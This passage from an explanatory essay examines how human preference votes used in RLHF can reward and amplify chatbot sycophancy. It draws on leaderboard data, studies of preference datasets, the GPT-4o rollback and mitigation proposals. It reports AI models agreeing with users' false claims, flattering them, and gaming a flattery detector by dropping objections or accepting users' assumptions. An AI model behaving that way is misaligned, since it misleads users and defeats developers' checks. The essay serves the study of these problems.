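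Ratings differ by only 0.25 points between sweeps and flips, and some of that difference may come from the voters. Participants who made several comparisons repeated their pattern of judgement 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. If people who tend to sweep also tend to give generous ratings, sweeps would get higher ratings even if their winners were no better. Prolific could check this by comparing the ratings the same person gave in sweeps and in flips.

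The pooled win rate leaves out votes without a winner. In HUMAINE these are about 13% of comparisons. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so just under two thirds had a winner.

For the same unchanged pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of decisive votes fell by about as much, while the share of ties didn't change. Individual voters also became more likely to choose "both are bad", by 1.90 points a month. People who would once have picked the better of two poor answers seem to have increasingly rejected both. Across the whole site, the share rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models were improving as voters became harder to satisfy.

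A developer who trains only on decisive votes loses this information. Those votes show which answer was better, not whether it was good enough, so training on old votes may lead a chatbot to imitate answers that people would now reject. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters to make a forced choice and to judge separately whether each answer is acceptable. Those judgements would need correcting for rising standards. For eighteen unchanged models, subtracting the monthly changes seen in other unchanged pairs reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

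### From votes to training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first uses votes to train a reward model, which scores each answer. The developer fits the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, using these scores in place of the chatbots' strengths.

The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this step, which real training only approximates:

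new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, not the regression coefficient in earlier formulas. A higher β means the developer cares more about reward and less about staying close to the starting chatbot.

Small preferences can have large effects under this formula. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistaken claims 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.113 higher than correction. That difference is the natural logarithm of 1.12, Prolific's within-model odds ratio for sycophancy. At a pressure of 10, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by 1.12 ten times, and the chatbot agrees 57% of the time. At a pressure of 20, it agrees 81% of the time, even though the voters' preference hasn't changed. The result also depends on the starting rate, since a chatbot that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 3% at a pressure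 of 10.

Shapira and colleagues also show that winning most votes doesn't determine whether optimisation makes a chatbot agree more or less. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is dangerously wrong, beats it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these votes. But in log-odds the heavy defeats outweigh the narrow wins, so agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the chatbot agree less. Stronger optimisation would make it agree more, because it would mostly stop giving the dangerous answers and keep giving the others. At an optimisation pressure of 1, the odds of agreement would be 35% higher than at the start.

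### How far flattery moves

The same formula can show what happens if a developer uses HUMAINE's pooled odds ratios in place of the within-model ones. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in substance and flattery, the two features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an SD of one. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two, training shifts the average of each feature by β times its weight. The weights are the natural logarithms of the odds ratios:

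| | Pooled weights | Within-model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of substance | 0.399 | 0.247 |
| Weight of flattery | 0.285 | 0.113 |
| Rise in flattery when substance rises by 1 SD | 0.72 SD | 0.46 SD |

Prolific's warning is based on the pooled weight for flattery being 2.5 times the within-model weight. But the pooled weight for substance is also larger, and only the ratio between the flattery and substance weights matters, because multiplying both by the same number has the same effect as raising β, which the developer chooses anyway. Relative to substance, flattery moves about 1.6 times as far under the pooled weights as under the within-model weights. That figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.9, based only on the 95% interval for the within-model odds ratio of sycophancy.

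The developer also gains less substance under the pooled weights. Suppose the penalty allows the same total movement as shifting one feature by a full SD. Substance then rises by 0.81 SD and flattery by 0.58 SD, compared with 0.91 SD and 0.42 SD under the within-model weights.

The least realistic assumption behind these figures is that all features have equal variance among the chatbot's own answers. A chatbot can easily write a more flattering version of an answer but can't always write a more useful one. Training shifts a feature in proportion to its variance, because it can only favour answers that the chatbot sometimes produces. If the SD of substance were half as large, substance would move a quarter as far. Flattery would then move 1.8 times as far as substance, even under the within-model weights. Unequal variances could therefore matter more than the choice between pooled and within-model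 weights.

Assuming independence is reasonable for these two features because they are almost uncorrelated in HUMAINE, but it would fail for substance and engagement. The assumption of constant weights is more doubtful. Earlier experiments suggest that people stop rewarding extra agreement beyond a certain level, and a reward model that doesn't capture this will keep pushing the chatbot past that level. Scoring error may also make the within-model weights too low, in which case the true excess could be smaller than 1.6 times.

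### Pairs from one model or two

The difference between the pooled and within-model weights can affect training only if the reward model learns from answers by different models. Suppose Oak reasons better than Pine and also flatters more. A reward model trained on votes between them isn't given their names, but it may still learn that flattering answers win. If the developer takes both answers from Oak, neither answer has an advantage in general strength, so this source of inflation in flattery's weight disappears. If people like flattery for itself, the more flattering of Oak's two answers will still win slightly more often, and the reward model will learn that preference.

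Even with answers from different models, the pooled odds ratio probably overstates how much a reward model will over-reward flattery. Prolific appears to have estimated the ratio from one feature at a time, whereas a reward model processes the whole text. If the reward model can detect Oak's better reasoning, it can attribute more of the win to reasoning and less to flattery. It over-rewards flattery most when the stronger model's real advantage is hard to detect, as with a correct fact that neither the voter nor the reward model can check.

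Taking both answers from one model has drawbacks. The developer can't reuse most public votes from Arena or HUMAINE and has to collect new ones as the chatbot changes. The two answers also tend to be more alike, so each vote provides less information about what people prefer. This design doesn't remove confounding by the quality of individual answers, and neither does controlling for model strength.

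### What preference data reward

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for sycophancy directly in datasets that developers use for this kind of training. Their benchmark covers social sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's self-image too much. A language model labelled whether an answer validated the user's feelings, avoided giving clear guidance or accepted the user's framing of the problem. The table shows how often it found each behaviour:

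| Behaviour | Advice questions: preferred | Advice questions: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

(The advice questions are 1,445 queries from three datasets. HH-RLHF contributed a random sample of 10,000 pairs.)

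The differences in validation and clear guidance are statistically significant, but they are small and may have other explanations. The comparison doesn't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. A preferred answer may avoid clear guidance because the question has no clear solution. The labels show that an answer was validating, which isn't always a fault.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They had a language model score how strongly each answer agreed with a claim by the user, and also judge whether the claim was valid. The last column below is calculated from their results:

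| Votes | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement is almost absent in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers, while Arena's pairs usually come from different models. Differences between models would produce this pattern if they inflated the preference in Arena, but the datasets also differ in their questions, voters and instructions. A regression on Arena's votes that estimates each model's strength would be a better test.

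Arena's voters seem to reward misplaced agreement in personal matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, agreeable answers won 23.4 percentage points more of the Arena votes than less agreeable ones, the largest of the listed results for Arena. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.2 points. These results only partly fit the paper's conclusion that the preference for agreement is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships was −2.3 points. Some of these gaps may be imprecise, because a category needed only 100 votes to be included.

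These preferences are much smaller than the sycophancy of finished chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots validated the user 72% of the time on open-ended advice questions, compared with 22% for people. A five-point difference between preferred and rejected answers is too small to explain that gap on its own, so either training amplifies it greatly or much of the sycophancy comes from somewhere else.

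### How much training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested amplification on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

The researchers next had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since they had measured the reward model's tendency on answers from a different model. But the reward models favoured correction on most questions, so optimisation doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic. The test also used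 existing reward models, which may have learned to favour agreement from something other than votes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of the same small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with different rewards. Each reward was a score from a language model that followed a written rubric. For each of twenty values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for copies trained for the opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

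The researchers had picked values that were likely to favour sycophancy, and twenty random values gave gaps in both directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect of human votes would be. But it shows that replacing voters with a language model isn't automatically safer. The supportiveness rubric, which a language model also wrote, rewarded answers that "validate their views". A developer who used an engagement score as a reward could introduce flattery in the same way.

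Much of the sycophancy may come from earlier stages of training. A chatbot usually starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points.

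In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. Larger models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other chatbots that had already gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy learned from those examples could therefore come from earlier votes.

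Different tests can also lead to different conclusions about when sycophancy appears. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model already leaned towards an answer that the user suggested with the question. When the user merely objected to an answer the model had given, base models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned correct answers under pressure, but the objections in their test escalated to detailed arguments and citations. The further training in Yao and colleagues' models included supervised fine-tuning, so their main result doesn't show that votes caused the change.

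None of these experiments compares a chatbot trained on pooled votes with a copy trained on votes adjusted for model strength. The extra flattery in the earlier illustration is therefore a prediction from HUMAINE's odds ratios that still needs a direct test.

### GPT-4o and Llama 4

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had proved too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company blamed training that put too much weight on short-term preference signals. This is the best-known case of a developer linking a sycophantic release to feedback from people. However, it is a single release, and outsiders can't check the explanation by retraining the model without those signals.

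The episode is also weak evidence about pooled votes in particular, because short-term preference signals need not be choices between two answers. If the signals came from people using a single chatbot, differences between models could not have inflated them. The sycophancy would then have to come from rewarding that model's flattery or from another part of training.

Context can also increase flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a short profile of the user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. That increase required no training and was more than twice the gap in their training experiment. An increase in flattery after a release could therefore come from a new memory feature instead of a new reward.

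Meta customised an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for human preference, which is a more direct way of tuning a model for votes. It fell when Arena controlled for tone and emoji, which suggests that its cheerful style had helped it win. But such a fall doesn't show how a developer trained a model, and voters may have had good reasons to like the style. More clearly, the rank of a version tuned for Arena's voters can't establish how a version without that tuning would rank.

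### Changing the target

A developer could remove the between-model inflation by including a strength term for each model when training the reward model, then dropping those terms before training the chatbot. As in a regression, the strength terms may absorb some of the credit for a strong model's accuracy. This method would also leave the within-model reward for flattery in place.

Removing the reward for flattery is harder. In a regression on a few features, an analyst can include a flattery score and then ignore its coefficient, as Prolific does for its taste board. But a reward model can detect flattery from the text itself, so if the flattery score is inaccurate, the model may still reward whatever the score misses.

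Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the chatbot from agreeing more often than it did before preference training. In the example where agreement scored 0.113 higher, the penalty would be 0.113, and the chatbot would still agree 30% of the time. The result is theoretical. To apply it, the developer needs to know which claims are false and detect agreement reliably, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

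Cheng and colleagues changed the preference data instead. For each prompt, they marked a validating answer as preferred if people had validated the user, and a non-validating answer if people had not. Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterwards, it did so 12 points less often than people. The same method reduced how often the model avoided giving clear guidance, from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below it. It did not reduce how often the model accepted the user's framing, which went from 30 points above the human rate to 32. The researchers used a reward model to check that the answers remained good, but they didn't test whether people would still choose the chatbot.

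Prolific is developing two further alternatives. The first, satisfaction-weighted wins, would give a vote more weight when the participant is more likely to use the winner again. Weighting by the average ratings would change very little. If two models each win 50 of 100 votes, one always by sweeps and the other always by flips, weighting sweeps by 4.52 and flips by 4.27 gives the first model 51.4% of the total, a lead of about 10 rating points. Counting only the part of each rating above 4 would give it 66%, but the data don't show which weighting is right.

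Satisfaction weighting could even increase the reward for flattery. In the experiments on personal advice described earlier, people who had talked to an affirming chatbot were more willing to return to it. A use-again rating may therefore have the same bias as the vote.

The other option is to rank models separately for each pattern of judgement. Prolific reports that win shares in its most frequently compared pairs differ by 25 to 40 points between patterns. Much of this difference could be circular, because the pattern comes from the same ratings as the vote. Suppose people usually trust Birch more than Cedar. Cedar will then be the winner in most votes that went to the less trusted model, even if most people prefer Birch overall. A separate ranking for these votes would put Cedar first, but it wouldn't show that there is a group of people who prefer Cedar.

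Patterns of judgement could still help a developer choose training data. If flattery wins mostly in flips, giving flips less weight would reduce the reward for it. Prolific could check where flattery wins by estimating the odds ratio for sycophancy separately in sweeps, focus votes and flips. But training only on sweeps would discard more than half of the votes, and flattery might also produce sweeps by making people rate everything about an answer more highly.

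### Gaming a published target

Developers can game any of these targets once they know how it works. Prolific agrees, and warns developers not to optimise for HUMAINE or any other preference benchmark. Keeping the conversations private only partly prevents this, because a developer can recruit similar people, collect new votes and learn the same preferences.

Controlling for flattery makes the flattery-detection score another target. A chatbot could stop praising users openly and instead leave out objections or accept their assumptions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model that learned to validate users less often than people do still accepted their framing 27 points more often.

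Some targets are still better than others. If a developer can raise a score most easily by adding praise, the score is a poor target even if it also rewards substance. A target that requires a chatbot to correct mistakes is harder to satisfy without helping the user, provided the developer can't see the test questions in advance. Training data and test data should therefore differ, and a developer could check each new version on a private set of prompts that contain users' mistakes.

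Such a check also needs a fixed standard. As Prolific points out, a leaderboard shows only relative positions, so the ranking would stay the same if every model became more flattering by the same amount. Prolific's scores suggest this had not happened by June 2026, since the correlation between a model's order of arrival and its sycophancy was only about 0.01. That result doesn't show whether developers avoided training on pooled votes or used them and then corrected for flattery.
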